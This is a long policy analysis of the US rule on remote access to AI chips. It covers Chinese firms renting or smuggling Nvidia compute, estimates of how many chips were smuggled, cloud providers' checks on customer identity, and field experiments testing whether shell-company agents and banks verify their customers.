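According to Legal 500's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule On Remote Access To Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the rule conflicts with BIS's 2009 opinion, repeated in 2014, that renting out computing capacity is not an export. BIS also supported the Remote Access Security Act, which would have given it explicit power over rentals. WilmerHale infers that BIS thought it needed a new law, and doubts that BIS has authority for every part of the rule.

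BIS calls the control a "logical extension" of existing ones. Export law already lets BIS restrict a chip because of what the buyer will do with it, such as use it in a weapons programme. Shipping 2,000 GPUs to a data centre is an export of goods whether the data centre uses them itself or rents them out, so BIS can argue that it is only adding one more prohibited use.

That argument is strong for new shipments but weaker when the chips have been in a foreign company's data centre for two years and only the customer changes. Here BIS relies on the EAR's existing definition of a transfer within a country, which includes a change in an item's end use or end user. A court would have to decide whether a tenant who never touches the chip is its end user, or whether only the operator is. The 2009 opinion supports the operator's side.

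A court could therefore uphold the licence requirement for exports and strike down the obligations covering chips already installed. Congress could remove much of the doubt by passing the remote access provisions that its leaders planned to attach to the annual defence bill. In the meantime, an operator that wants more American chips has little to gain from suing the agency that licenses them.

### The claim that some rentals have needed a licence since 2023

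BIS also asserts in the rule that some rentals were already illegal without a licence. It bases this on section 744.23 of the EAR and on controls that took effect in November 2023 under BIS's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Those controls covered chips sent to any country "for" a company headquartered in China. BIS now interprets "for" to include cases where such a company remotely uses more than 50% of a data centre's computing power. It says companies in violation should submit a voluntary self-disclosure.

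The 50% test and the new threshold cover different data centres:

| Data centre | Rented to Chinese companies | Needed a licence since 2023, on BIS's reading? | Over 12 million TPP? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 H100s | 600 to one company | Yes | No (9.5 million) |
| 10,000 H100s | 1,000 to one company | No | Yes (15.8 million) |
| 10,000 H100s | 6,000 to one company | Yes | Yes (95 million) |
| 10,000 H100s | 600 to each of ten companies | Probably not | Yes (95 million) |

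In the last case, Chinese companies use 60% of the data centre, but none of them is its main user.

BIS's interpretation has some basis in ordinary language. If an operator builds a data centre for one Chinese tenant and buys every chip to fill that tenant's order, people would naturally say the chips are for the tenant. A ban on selling chips to a Chinese company's foreign subsidiary would also achieve little if a local firm could buy the same chips and rent them all to that subsidiary.

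But few people seem to have read the 2023 rule this way at the time. Mondaq's *Semiconductor And Advanced Computing Export Control Rules* (2023), a summary published when the rule came out, explains the wording as a way to stop Chinese companies from getting chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches. BIS asked for comments that autumn on what to do about rented computing power, which suggests it did not think it had already restricted the largest rentals.

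BIS's later guidance does not settle the matter. According to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*, the May 2025 warning about training models for Chinese companies concerned only possible weapons or military-intelligence uses. Such a narrow warning would have been odd if the rentals already needed a licence for any purpose. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS Clarifies Export Licensing Requirement for Advanced Computing Items* reports that BIS added in mid-2026 that genuine data-centre operators complying with the EAR could keep using the chips they had.

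Morrison Foerster calls BIS's claims about past rentals contestable, and National Law Review mocks the idea that a prohibition could have existed for three years without anyone noticing. The record supports the critics. BIS can adopt a broader interpretation in future, but it would struggle to prove that an operator knowingly broke a requirement BIS had never clearly stated.

Disclosing an old contract could reduce the penalty, but an operator would be reporting conduct it may believe was legal. Staying silent is riskier if the operator now needs a licence for the same customer, because the application will reveal the contract.

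### Customers' customers

The rule depends on operators knowing who uses their machines. BIS can reasonably expect them to know this for large contracts. Operators already negotiate those individually, so asking who owns the customer adds little work.

The total is harder to calculate because the threshold applies to all covered companies together. An operator with many small customers has to identify every Chinese one to know whether it is close to the limit. In principle, 758 companies that rent one H100 each could exceed it. Egan and Heim designed their scheme so that most customers would never face the full checks, but a large operator under the new rule can safely skip those checks only if it has another way to rule out Chinese ownership.

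Indirect access is even harder to check. An operator can ask a Singaporean start-up whether it trains models for Chinese clients, but the start-up may consider its client list confidential, and the operator can't verify the answer from billing records. If a customer rents bare-metal servers and sublets them, it may be the only party that knows who is using them. In that case the operator needs the customer's cooperation to identify the users, and the chip seller has to get the information through the operator.

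For BIS, "knowledge" requires at least a high probability, but not certainty. That threshold protects operators, but the presumption against data centres that can't provide information weakens the protection. An honest operator whose customer won't name its clients may be treated like one that is hiding a Chinese tenant, and could lose its chip supply. Operators will probably write disclosure duties into their contracts and turn away customers who refuse. This would give them signed statements about their customers' customers, although a customer determined to evade the rule could still lie.

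### First responses from companies and governments

Nvidia reportedly refuses to supply companies that rent more than half of their GPUs to Chinese customers. This resembles BIS's 50% test, but a large operator could meet Nvidia's condition and still exceed the new threshold. For example, a company with 10,000 H100s in one data centre could rent 4,900 of them to Chinese customers. Those chips have a combined TPP of about 78 million, more than six times the threshold.

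Law firms have mostly told clients to review their customers' ownership, work out how much computing power covered companies use, and decide before February whether to apply for a licence. Holland & Knight also advises them to prepare for enforcement inquiries. The Asian operators now looking for American tenants may lose less by giving up Chinese customers than by being cut off from new chips, at least while rents are high.

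Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their GPU imports and power use, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The announcement seems to have come in the week before BIS released its rule, so it was not a direct response. It could still help Malaysia's case with BIS, which considers a country's own export controls when it reviews licence applications. Comparing the two figures could reveal missing hardware. A site with 10,000 imported H100s would need roughly 15 megawatts to run them all, so a reported draw of 3 megawatts would suggest that many of the chips were idle or somewhere else. But the figures would not show who was renting the chips, since a data centre could report the same imports and power use whether its customer was a Chinese company or a Malaysian bank.

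## Documented cases of restricted users obtaining compute

Chinese organisations have gained access to restricted American chips mainly by renting them in other countries, which US law generally allowed until November 2026, and by buying chips smuggled into China in breach of export controls.

Journalists, public procurement notices and criminal investigations revealed nearly all the known cases. The cases show which routes people used and sometimes how many chips were involved, but not the rate of evasion. A public university that has to publish its purchases is easier to find than a private company, and nobody has counted the customers that providers turned away.

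### Shenzhen University's Amazon account

In March 2024 a tender document showed that Shenzhen University had spent 200,000 yuan (about $28,000) on an Amazon Web Services account with access to servers containing H100s and their predecessor, A100s. The United States had banned exports of both chips to China. Taipei Times (2024), carrying a Reuters investigation, reported that the university bought the service through a Chinese intermediary for an unspecified project. The number of chips is not public. At the average H100 rental price in late 2023, $6.62 per chip per hour, the money would have paid for one eight-chip server for about 22 days.

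Reuters found at least 11 Chinese organisations that had sought restricted US technology or cloud services, many of them through intermediaries, according to SiliconANGLE (2024). Some may not have obtained what they sought, and ThePrint's list of the cases includes a purchase that Reuters could not confirm. Another case on the list is a state-backed chip-design centre that spent 600,000 yuan on an overseas Amazon account to use Claude 3, which Anthropic does not offer in China. Because the centre sought access to a model rather than to chips, a rule on chip rentals alone would not have covered the purchase.

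Amazon said it complied with US law, which did not prohibit renting the chips to the university. The November 2026 rule would probably not stop a similar purchase, because one eight-chip server is far below its threshold. An identity check on every customer might have identified the university, but only if the intermediary had named it.

Procurement notices also show restricted hardware inside China. C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) lists contracts awarded between July 2025 and January 2026, including one for four A100s at a state telecommunications research institute. Such a contract does not prove smuggling, because Chinese companies could import A100s legally before the 2022 controls.

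### Rentals in Malaysia, Indonesia and Japan

In early 2025, an unnamed Chinese AI developer was renting about 300 servers with advanced Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre, according to Mint's *Chinese AI firms use foreign data centres for chips*, which draws on accounts from people involved in the work. At eight chips per server, that is about 2,400 GPUs. The developer rented through companies registered in the region and planned to bring the finished model back to China.

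Mint adds that several intermediaries usually stand between Nvidia and the Chinese user, which makes it hard to tell whether anyone has broken US rules. According to Fortune (2025), Malaysia's trade ministry responded to reports of such use by promising to act against companies that violated Malaysian or international trade regulations. China's foreign ministry said it required Chinese companies to obey local law.

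*The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026) describes two other rentals. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 Nvidia chips in an Indonesian data centre. The chips were from the Blackwell generation, which succeeded the H100's. The Wall Street Journal revealed the rental in November 2025. The next month Tencent, one of China's largest technology companies, agreed to pay $1.2 billion for access to 15,000 B200s, a Blackwell model, through a Japanese cloud provider.

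At 40% utilisation, INF Tech's 2,300 Blackwell chips would take about eight weeks to perform 10^25 FLOP, the threshold in the EU's AI Act, and about 18 months to perform 10^26. Tan therefore understates what these chips could do by saying the company had enough to adapt a leading model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. Tencent's 15,000 chips could perform 10^26 FLOP in less than three months.

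Alibaba and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, also trained models on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia. Tan says such rentals were perfectly legal at the time. BIS's later claim about tenants that use more than half of a data centre might apply to some of these rentals, but the published accounts do not give each tenant's share of the data centre.

Much of this capacity is in the Malaysian state of Johor, near Singapore. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, an analysis from November 2026, uses Epoch AI's data on large data centres and finds that three Johor sites hold about 94% of the tracked overseas compute at locations linked to Chinese tenants. DayOne, a data-centre company, runs two of them and gets 69% of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk believes is ByteDance. Most of the rest is at the American company Oracle's site on the Indonesian island of Batam. Together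 the Johor and Batam sites added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026. ChinaTalk infers who the tenants are, so the amount of compute linked to Chinese tenants is less certain than the size of the buildings.

Chinese companies that wanted to own chips abroad faced stricter rules. ByteDance and Alibaba applied for licences to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, and BIS returned the applications without action. But Quartz (2026) reports that after the US government stopped enforcing the AI Diffusion Rule in May 2025, some subsidiaries may have bought chips without applying. NTD's *US Takes Step to Halt Nvidia AI Chip Shipments to Chinese Firms* reports that the number of chips is unclear.

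Some large deals fell through in November 2026. ChinaTalk reports that Oracle cancelled a five-year lease of 100,000 chips to Tencent early in the month, after US officials expressed concern. After BIS released its rule, Moonshot AI, the Beijing developer of the Kimi models, abandoned a $150 million contract for B300s in an Indonesian data centre. The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026) reports that Moonshot had agreed to pay about half in advance, when 15% is typical. At the $7.19 an hour that B300s cost in Asia later that month, the contract would have rented about 2,400 chips for a year, more than ten times the rule's threshold.

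Other projects may need licences. One is a Malaysian data centre due to open in 2027 and expected to serve a large Chinese technology company, according to a New York Times report relayed in Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its ‘no sell’*. The Japanese provider may also need a licence if it still serves Tencent, because 15,000 B200s have 45 times the computing power that the rule allows without one.

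### Moonshot and the chips in Thailand

In July 2026 Michael Kratsios, the White House science director, accused Moonshot of breaking export rules to build Kimi K3, which it released that month. He wrote on X that the company had "acquired GB300-equipped servers" and had used GB300s in Thailand, probably for training. The GB300 combines B300 chips with a general-purpose processor, both made by Nvidia.

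Kratsios published no evidence. The Next Web's *White House accuses Moonshot of distilling Anthropic’s Fable to build Kimi K3* does not name the owner of the servers in Thailand or give the number of chips, and Moonshot did not respond to requests for comment. The two parts of the accusation also differ legally, because Moonshot would have needed a licence to buy GB300s, even for use in Thailand, whereas renting them there was generally lawful.

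Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, offered separate evidence in November. He concluded that Moonshot, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Ant Group had all developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, according to Business Standard's *US moves to restrict China's remote access to AI chips*. ChinaTalk says he did so by finding the chips' "fingerprint" in six models. If he is right, Moonshot had access to Blackwells somewhere, but no one can tell from a model whether its developer rented the chips in Thailand or used smuggled ones in China.

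Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in response to Moonshot's Kimi K3 that sanctions and additions to the Entity List were possible. These measures could make it harder for Moonshot to raise money or rent chips but could not withdraw Kimi K3, because anyone can already download it.

### Megaspeed

Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company founded in 2023, may have both rented chips to Chinese customers and sent hardware to China. It had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia GPUs, worth at least $4.6 billion, by November 2025. Nvidia catalogued servers equivalent to about 86,000 GPUs at Megaspeed's sites, according to reporting quoted in Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). The remaining 50,000 might have gone to China, but could also have been in storage or at sites Nvidia had not checked. Epoch AI's estimates of how many reached China range from none to all of them.

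The US Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. According to a joint statement from the Department of Justice (2026) and the Commerce Department, investigators asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. The next month, BIS agents and Singaporean officials inspected Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, and Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list.

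The New York Times made the case public that October. According to Tom's Hardware's *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, the newspaper alleged that Megaspeed had bought about $2 billion of Nvidia chips and either made them available to Chinese companies or re-exported them to China. Only the re-exports would clearly have been illegal. An inspector can count servers but needs usage records to find out who has been renting them.

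Putting Megaspeed on the list may not have cut off its supply. The New York Times later reported that a Malaysian subsidiary received large shipments of Nvidia chips for another eight months. Nvidia said the Commerce Department had permitted it to ship to Megaspeed, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*.

The Commerce and Justice Departments confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed on 17 November 2026. They announced no charges against the company, which says it complies with all laws. MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten* reports that Senator Maria Cantwell accused the Commerce Department of delaying restrictions despite repeated warnings. BIS had not put Megaspeed on the Entity List.

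### Smuggling prosecutions

By November 2026, US prosecutors under the Trump administration had charged 17 people in six investigations into alleged chip smuggling worth billions of dollars. In the largest case, prosecutors accuse employees of Supermicro, an American server maker, of selling $2.5 billion of servers to a company that passed most of them on to China through brokers. The indictment explicitly traces only $510 million of servers to China, according to Epoch AI, which estimates that the full $2.5 billion would represent about 80,000 chips, or 141,000 H100-equivalents.

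Other cases are smaller. A plea deal links the company Hao Global to 1,776 H100s that apparently reached China. Police in California arrested a man accused of smuggling more than $300 million worth of Nvidia chips.

Singapore charged three men with fraud in 2025 over servers worth $390 million. The servers had gone to Malaysia, but a Singaporean minister said the government did not know whether they had stayed there (Fortune, 2025). The fraud case could therefore go ahead without proof that any chip had reached China.

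### Estimates of the total smuggled

*Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a Center for a New American Security paper, estimates that smugglers took between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024. The median estimate was about 140,000 chips, or roughly 10% of the training compute China acquired that year. The estimates come from a probabilistic model based on cases reported in the press, which accounts for the possibility that some reports were inaccurate.

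Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for restricted chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, although Grunewald and Fist call these data patchy and probably unreliable. They attribute the shortage of better evidence partly to BIS's limited staff. BIS had only six export control officers for East, South and Southeast Asia, and Chinese law restricted its investigations in China.

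Epoch AI's April 2026 estimate is larger and covers both 2024 and 2025. The total is 660,000 H100-equivalents (90% range 290,000 to 1.6 million), or about a third of China's compute. This excludes chips that Chinese companies rent abroad.

Epoch AI combined two estimates. For the first, it added up chips that had allegedly left legitimate supply chains, then lowered the total to account for claims that might be false and raised it to account for undetected cases, which gave a median of 530,000. For the second, it multiplied the estimated number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each one sold, then added an allowance for buyers who did not use dealers, which gave 700,000. The combined median is close to the higher figure because both distributions include a small chance of very large totals.

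| Estimate | Period | Median, H100-equivalents | 90% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grunewald and Fist | 2024 | 103,000 | 13,000–599,000 |
| ChinaTalk | 2024–2025 | 452,000 | 194,000–1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To end of 2025 | 660,000 | 290,000–1.6 million |

The estimates broadly agree, but they are not independent. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS paper's figure for 2024, and Epoch AI based much of its model of Chinese dealers on the same paper.

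Two unresolved cases, Supermicro and Megaspeed, account for about 252,000 of the 282,000 H100-equivalents (89%) in Epoch AI's count of alleged diversions. A court ruling or a full inventory of Megaspeed's servers could change the total substantially.

The assumed detection rate affects the estimate even more. Epoch AI assumes that investigators and journalists have found between 10% and 80% of diverted chips, with a median of 25%. It bases these figures partly on research into tax evasion and corporate fraud. If every allegation were true, the total would be about 350,000 H100-equivalents at 80% detection and 2.8 million at 10%. Smuggling on some scale is well documented, but no one has measured the detection rate for AI chips.

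### Chips outside the rental rules

Rental rules do not cover private compute in China, some of which is American hardware that Chinese companies bought legally. Chinese customers imported almost $18 billion of Nvidia's H20, a slower chip designed to comply with earlier controls, before the US government restricted it in April 2025. Epoch AI estimates that these chips have as much computing power as around 220,000 H100s.

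Chinese chips, mainly Huawei's Ascend processors, are the other source of compute for restricted users. DeepSeek is adapting its software to run on them, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, and Z.AI, also known as Zhipu, has a data centre that uses only Chinese chips. A US rule on renting Nvidia hardware does not apply to either company's use of these chips.

Chinese chips have not replaced Nvidia's for training. Grunewald and Fist cite data showing that developers had used Chinese chips to train only two of the 22 notable models made entirely in China by 2025. In *U.S. moves to prevent China from remotely accessing advanced semi-conductor chips* (Pak, 2026), the consultant Paul Triolo says that Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia and that domestic chipmakers cannot meet demand. He thinks this could start to change in 2027.

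Controls on rentals may speed up the growth of China's chip industry by giving Chinese chipmakers more customers. The Chinese government also wants to build up the industry, and has blocked imports of H200s that Washington was willing to allow, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*.

Controls on manufacturing can still affect chips that Chinese companies design but foreign factories make. ChinaTalk reports that TSMC and Samsung paused some shipments to ByteDance and Baidu after the November rule tightened checks on such orders. Chips made in China are harder to restrict, although US controls on chipmaking equipment affect how many chips Chinese factories can produce.

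### Which controls apply to each route

| Route | Examples | Legal position at the time | Relevant control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rental abroad | Shenzhen University, INF Tech, Tencent | Generally lawful; BIS now disputes this for tenants using more than half of a site | Identity checks and remote access licences |
| Concealed ownership | Renters or buyers acting for an undisclosed Chinese company | Often lawful for rentals; purchases of restricted chips needed a licence | Checks on beneficial owners and on customers' customers |
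| Diverted hardware | The alleged Supermicro scheme; possibly Megaspeed | Illegal without a licence | Export enforcement, inspections and chip tracking |
| Domestic chips and private compute | Huawei Ascend chips; legally imported H20s | Lawful | No rental control; limits on chipmaking affect future supply |

A single company can obtain compute in several ways. Moonshot rented chips abroad, has been accused of buying restricted servers, and now plans to approach Chinese chipmakers. Stricter rental checks might therefore make smuggled or domestic chips more attractive, and the value of the checks depends partly on how much those other sources can supply.

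### What losing rented compute would cost

ChinaTalk estimates that rented chips abroad made up about a fifth of China's AI compute in November 2026. Their share of the compute suitable for training the most advanced models was larger, about a third, because they sit in bigger clusters than most Chinese chips. This equaled roughly 1.2 million H100s. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, expected rentals to reach a quarter of China's total by the end of 2026 and a third a year later, according to Business Standard. ChinaTalk had put the share at more than a third in April, before it revised its model, so these figures are rough.

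Moonshot is especially exposed because it trains its models on rented chips and prefers overseas providers. An anonymous source in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* said the company expects the time between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to a year or more if it loses all overseas compute. The source said capacity in China could not make up the difference, and that Kimi K4 might not appear until mid-2027. This forecast assumes a complete cut-off, but BIS could still license some rentals.

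The rule's effect on Z.AI's delays is hard to isolate. The company had planned to release GLM-5.5, a model with about 3 trillion parameters, in November 2026. One source told Reuters that the new restrictions could push the release into 2027, but the model was already late. American companies had made it harder to use their models for distillation, which means training a model on another model's answers. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, said in VOA's *US curbs on overseas computing could delay flagship Chinese SI models* (2026) that limits on distillation would have an effect sooner, because they hamper the refinement of existing models. He expected the loss of rented chips to matter more for the large training runs behind new flagship models.

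ChinaTalk modelled how much later Chinese companies as a whole would reach a given amount of compute in clusters of more than 2,000 chips. Each 10% of rented compute that the rule stops adds slightly more than a month to the delay by the end of 2028. The rule would therefore have to stop roughly half of rented compute to cause the six-month delay in the article's title. Chinese models might fall behind by less than the compute delay, since developers can also copy methods or distil other companies' models.

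The rule's effectiveness will depend on licences, enforcement and its exemption for recommender systems. ByteDance might claim that exemption for part of its capacity in Johor. Moonshot has asked at least one European data centre about renting 8,000 or more GPUs, a rental that would need a licence.

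## How well identity checks work in practice

The November 2026 rule leaves most of the checking to private companies, which must find out who owns their customers and sometimes who their customers' customers are. Most providers ask new renters for much less. Company-formation agents and banks have had similar duties for longer, and their record shows how private sellers respond to such duties.

### What providers ask of a new renter

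The providers compared here are large clouds, GPU clouds and marketplaces that publish their sign-up steps, payment rules or terms of service. This is a convenience sample, so it can't show how common each practice is. Written policy can also differ from practice, since a provider may investigate customers without announcing it or fail to enforce its own terms.

Outside India, a new customer of Amazon Web Services (AWS) gives an email address, contact details and a payment method, then enters a code sent to their phone. AWS says activation typically takes minutes. Microsoft asks anyone opening a free Azure account for a phone number and a non-prepaid card to confirm that they are not a bot. DigitalOcean's *Payment Methods* gives a similar reason for requiring payment details. These checks help against spam and unpaid bills but reveal little about who controls a corporate customer.

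Google asks for a photo ID and a card or bank statement only "on rare occasions", after suspicious activity, according to Google Cloud's *Verify Your Payment Information*. The customer's projects keep running while Google checks the documents.

AWS goes much further in India, where cybersecurity regulations require it to verify identities. According to AWS's *Manage accounts in India*, a company must provide a certificate of incorporation or a tax card, choose an ownership type, state the main purpose of the account and name a senior manager. AWS checks that the document number is valid and the name matches, and it gives no access until the customer passes. A hyperscaler can therefore check even its smallest customers when a government requires it. But the published steps don't require a company to name its beneficial owners, so a restricted company's Indian subsidiary could pass with genuine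 papers.

Some GPU clouds limit spending instead. Runpod's default limit is $80 an hour, according to its *Billing overview*, and it rises automatically as an account builds a history. A customer who wants a higher limit immediately has to describe the intended use to support staff. At the October 2026 neocloud price of $2.74 per H100-hour, $80 an hour rents 29 chips, enough for three eight-chip servers that can each run a trillion-parameter model.

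Several providers accept cryptocurrency. Vultr's *What payment methods do you accept* lists it alongside cards, PayPal, Alipay and UnionPay. DigitalOcean accepts it from some customers, up to $10,000 per transaction. Runpod takes it through payment processors and tells customers to complete any KYC checks the processors require. The processor may then hold the identity documents, while the GPU cloud has only an account name and a receipt.

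Other companies are stricter about payment. Genesis Cloud accepts only credit cards with 3D Secure, which requires the cardholder's bank to confirm the purchase (Panchal, *Payment Method Requirements for Genesis Cloud Services*). Database Mart, a hosting company, may ask business customers for a licence or registration certificate.

| Provider | Identity information | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| AWS, outside India | Email, contact details, phone code | Any valid method |
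| AWS, India | The same, plus an official document, ownership type and purpose | Card |
| Google Cloud | Photo ID after suspicious activity | Card or bank account |
| Microsoft Azure, free account | Phone number | Card, not prepaid |
| Runpod | Use-case details for a quick increase in the spending limit | Card, cryptocurrency, or invoice above $5,000 |
| Vast.ai | Verified email address | Card or cryptocurrency, from $5 |
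| San Francisco Compute | Account application and a declaration about sanctions | Card or prepaid balance |

Vast.ai has stricter requirements for some hosts than for renters. According to the help page *Datacenter Status*, a host that wants to be listed on the marketplace as a data centre must send its owners' government IDs, company records and a contract or invoice from the building. These documents help renters trust the machines, but they don't identify the renters.

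Marketplaces and GPU clouds often rely on customers' own statements about sanctions. Under San Francisco Compute's *Terms of Service* (2025), customers declare that they are not on the Entity List or in an embargoed country, and that no such party owns or controls them. The named countries include Iran, North Korea and Russia, but not China, so a Chinese-owned company in Singapore that appears on no restricted list could make the declaration truthfully. San Francisco Compute also states that it gives no warranty about its customers' identity.

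Resellers mostly take on these duties by contract. San Francisco Compute lets customers resell unused time on its marketplace with permission, and CoreWeave's *Terms of Service* provide for authorised resellers. GMI Cloud's *Sanctions and Export Control Compliance Policy* (2026) extends the customer's promise to sublicensees and end users, but describes no procedure for checking it. If GMI Cloud discovers that a customer lied, the promise gives it grounds to act against them.

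Access can be harder to get than the sign-up rules suggest. In a post on Google's developer forum, *A Student's Detailed 2-Day Journey*, a student complains that they could not rent a single T4, a small GPU, even after verifying their identity and paying for an account. Google limits GPU use through quotas as well as identity checks. It is unclear from one complaint how often this happens, or whether a quota would stop a better-funded customer.

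### An experiment with fictitious clients

The most detailed field evidence comes from agents who set up companies for clients, including shell companies, which can own property and hold bank accounts but have no real business. Most shell companies are legal, but criminals use them to hide who controls money. International Financial Action Task Force (FATF) standards require that authorities be able to identify the real owner, which usually depends on the agent having collected proof of identity.

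Findley, Nielson and Sharman tested whether agents did so for *Global Shell Games* by posing as 21 consultants who wanted to buy a company. They sent 7,466 inquiries to 3,773 agents in 182 countries, mostly in 2010 and 2011, asking about the price and the documents required. The agents did not know they were part of a study, and the researchers never completed a purchase.

The researchers chose at random which version of the email each agent received, so they could attribute differences in the average response to the wording. In the baseline version, the client came from a rich country with little corruption, such as Sweden or New Zealand. In another, the client worked on government procurement in a country with a reputation for corruption, such as Uzbekistan. In a third, the client worked for Muslim charities in Saudi Arabia and came from a country that the researchers associated with terrorist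 financing. Other versions offered extra money for confidentiality or mentioned the rules and possible penalties.

An agent counted as fully compliant only if it asked for a certified copy of a government photo ID. Of the agents who replied, 48% did not ask for proper identification, including 22% who asked for none. The next table covers the international sample, which included few US agents.

| Client in the email | No reply | Refused | Asked for no ID | Asked for some ID | Asked for certified ID |
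|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 44.9% | 11.1% | 8.7% | 16.5% | 18.9% |
| Corruption risk | 53.6% | 8.4% | 8.9% | 14.0% | 15.2% |
| Terrorism risk | 58.1% | 10.1% | 5.4% | 11.1% | 15.3% |
| Offered extra money | 49.9% | 12.3% | 6.0% | 17.6% | 14.2% |
| Mentioned penalties | 49.6% | 7.6% | 7.6% | 19.3% | 15.9% |

Agents should have been more careful with the client who posed a corruption risk, but they were as likely to offer him a company without identification as they were the baseline client. They asked him for certified documents less often, mainly because fewer of them replied. Among those who did reply, 33% asked for certified ID, compared with 34% for the baseline client. The client who posed a terrorism risk would have had to contact about 18 agents to find one that required no documents, compared with 11 or 12 for the baseline client.

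Agents who did not answer may have been discreetly refusing, so the researchers sent them a harmless follow-up. Over 90% ignored that too, which suggests that most of them never answer strangers or foreign clients.

Whether agents check ID seems to depend more on enforcement than on a country's wealth. A client would have had to contact about 25 agents in tax havens to find one that asked for no ID, but only about eight in rich countries. No agent in Jersey, the Cayman Islands or the Bahamas offered an anonymous company. Findley and colleagues credit licensing and audits, noting that several countries that regulate their agents had near-perfect records. The United States did not license agents, and only 10 of the 1,722 US agents in a separate sample asked for certified documents.

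Telling agents about the international rules made no clear difference, but mentioning the US tax authority reduced the share of US agents who offered a company without identification from 11.1% to 7.6%. *Anonymous shell companies*, a journal article by Allred, Findley and colleagues based on the same experiment, confirms that firms in rich countries complied less than those in developing ones.

The researchers repeated the experiment in 2020 and 2021. *Does Changing the Rules Change Behaviour?* (Findley, Gullo and colleagues, 2022) reports that agents offered a company without identification in response to 10% of approaches, up from 8.7% a decade earlier. Requests for certified ID fell from 9.7% to 5.6%, although refusals rose from 10.5% to 14.5%. The sample had also changed, because some agents had left the business and a more thorough search had found others that may never serve foreigners.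 Compliance had therefore not clearly worsened, but it showed no sign of improvement after ten years of new laws.

Many of those laws created public registers of company owners. According to the paper, Britain's register did not require proof, and one entry named a Mr Jesus Christ who lived in "Heaven". Under Egan and Heim's scheme, compute providers would compare customers' answers with government registers. If a register accepts unverified entries, a match may show only that the customer gave the same false name to the register and the provider.

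The same paper compares the agents' behaviour with a database of financial laws in 61 countries and territories. In 2010, places with stricter laws tended to have more compliant agents, but the laws accounted for only about 17% of the variation in compliance. Agents in the United States were much less compliant than expected from the country's laws.

### Banks under the same duty

Banks face more supervision than company agents and employ large compliance departments. Findley, Nielson and Sharman (2024) tested them in *Banking bad?* by creating shell companies and asking internationally connected banks around the world for corporate accounts. Some of the companies showed signs of corruption, terrorist financing or tax evasion, while others looked harmless.

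Banks are supposed to examine risky customers more closely, but they barely distinguished between the companies when deciding whether to respond, offer an account or identify the owners. ICIJ's *Researchers took shell companies on a global shopping trip with financial institutions* (2021) describes this as banks continuing to turn a blind eye. Findley and colleagues suggest instead that staff followed a routine rather than weighing risk against profit, because the amount of money on offer also made little difference.

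Senior officials at FATF have made similar criticisms. Its president complained in 2021 that most banks checked that forms were complete without looking at the real risks. Two years earlier, its executive secretary had said that banks' preventive measures had "a 100% failure rate". He meant that banks were not assessing risk properly, not that the measures had never stopped a criminal.

Banks must also report suspicious transactions, but filing many reports doesn't necessarily mean that a bank is careful. Gao, Pacelli and Schneemeier (2022) compared US banks that benefited to different degrees from the growth of shale gas. To isolate the effect on the banks, they looked at reports from states unrelated to the gas boom. Banks that benefited more filed fewer suspicious-activity reports. A larger number of reports also predicted later violations.

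Gao and colleagues conclude that lax banks and criminal customers tend to find each other, plausibly because a bank short of new deposits has more need of doubtful customers. Compute providers with idle chips could likewise accept riskier customers. A regulator that judged a GPU cloud by how many reports it files might mistake a risky customer base for good checking.

Compliance costs are easier to measure than the crime that banks prevent. Heim and Egan cite an estimate of $56.7 billion for the United States and Canada in 2022, but this measures only spending. Even the total money seized would reveal little about the transactions that investigators missed. *Global Shell Games* makes this point about official statistics, and the researchers sent their own test clients for that reason.

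### Does the comparison hold for compute?

Shortly before President Biden's 2023 order on AI, the technology newsletter Interconnected argued that cloud companies would be easier to regulate than banks. The United States had more than 4,000 banks but only a handful of important AI clouds, and the largest clouds already met strict compliance standards for their banking customers. The argument still holds for the largest training runs but is weaker for small rentals, which hundreds of neocloud sites and marketplace hosts can now provide.

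Large buyers are also easier to examine because they negotiate individual contracts. CoreWeave's contract with Meta, filed with the US securities regulator, defines which affiliates count as controlled by a company and attaches CoreWeave's usage policy. A provider can spend weeks on checks for a $100 million contract, while a company agent answering a stranger's email has little time to investigate a sale worth a few hundred dollars. But the bank experiment suggests that more money doesn't automatically bring closer scrutiny, so a regulator would need to specify the checks and inspect the results.

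Verifying who owns a corporate customer is no easier for compute providers than for financial firms. A shell company costs between a few hundred and a few thousand dollars and can be set up within days. Renting one eight-chip H100 server for four days costs about $2,100, so the price of a shell company would not deter anyone who wanted a cluster.

The 25% ownership threshold in the Department of Commerce's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule* also leaves room for evasion. Five partners who each own 20% of a company would all fall below it. The provider would have to identify whoever controls the company, which a share register may not show.

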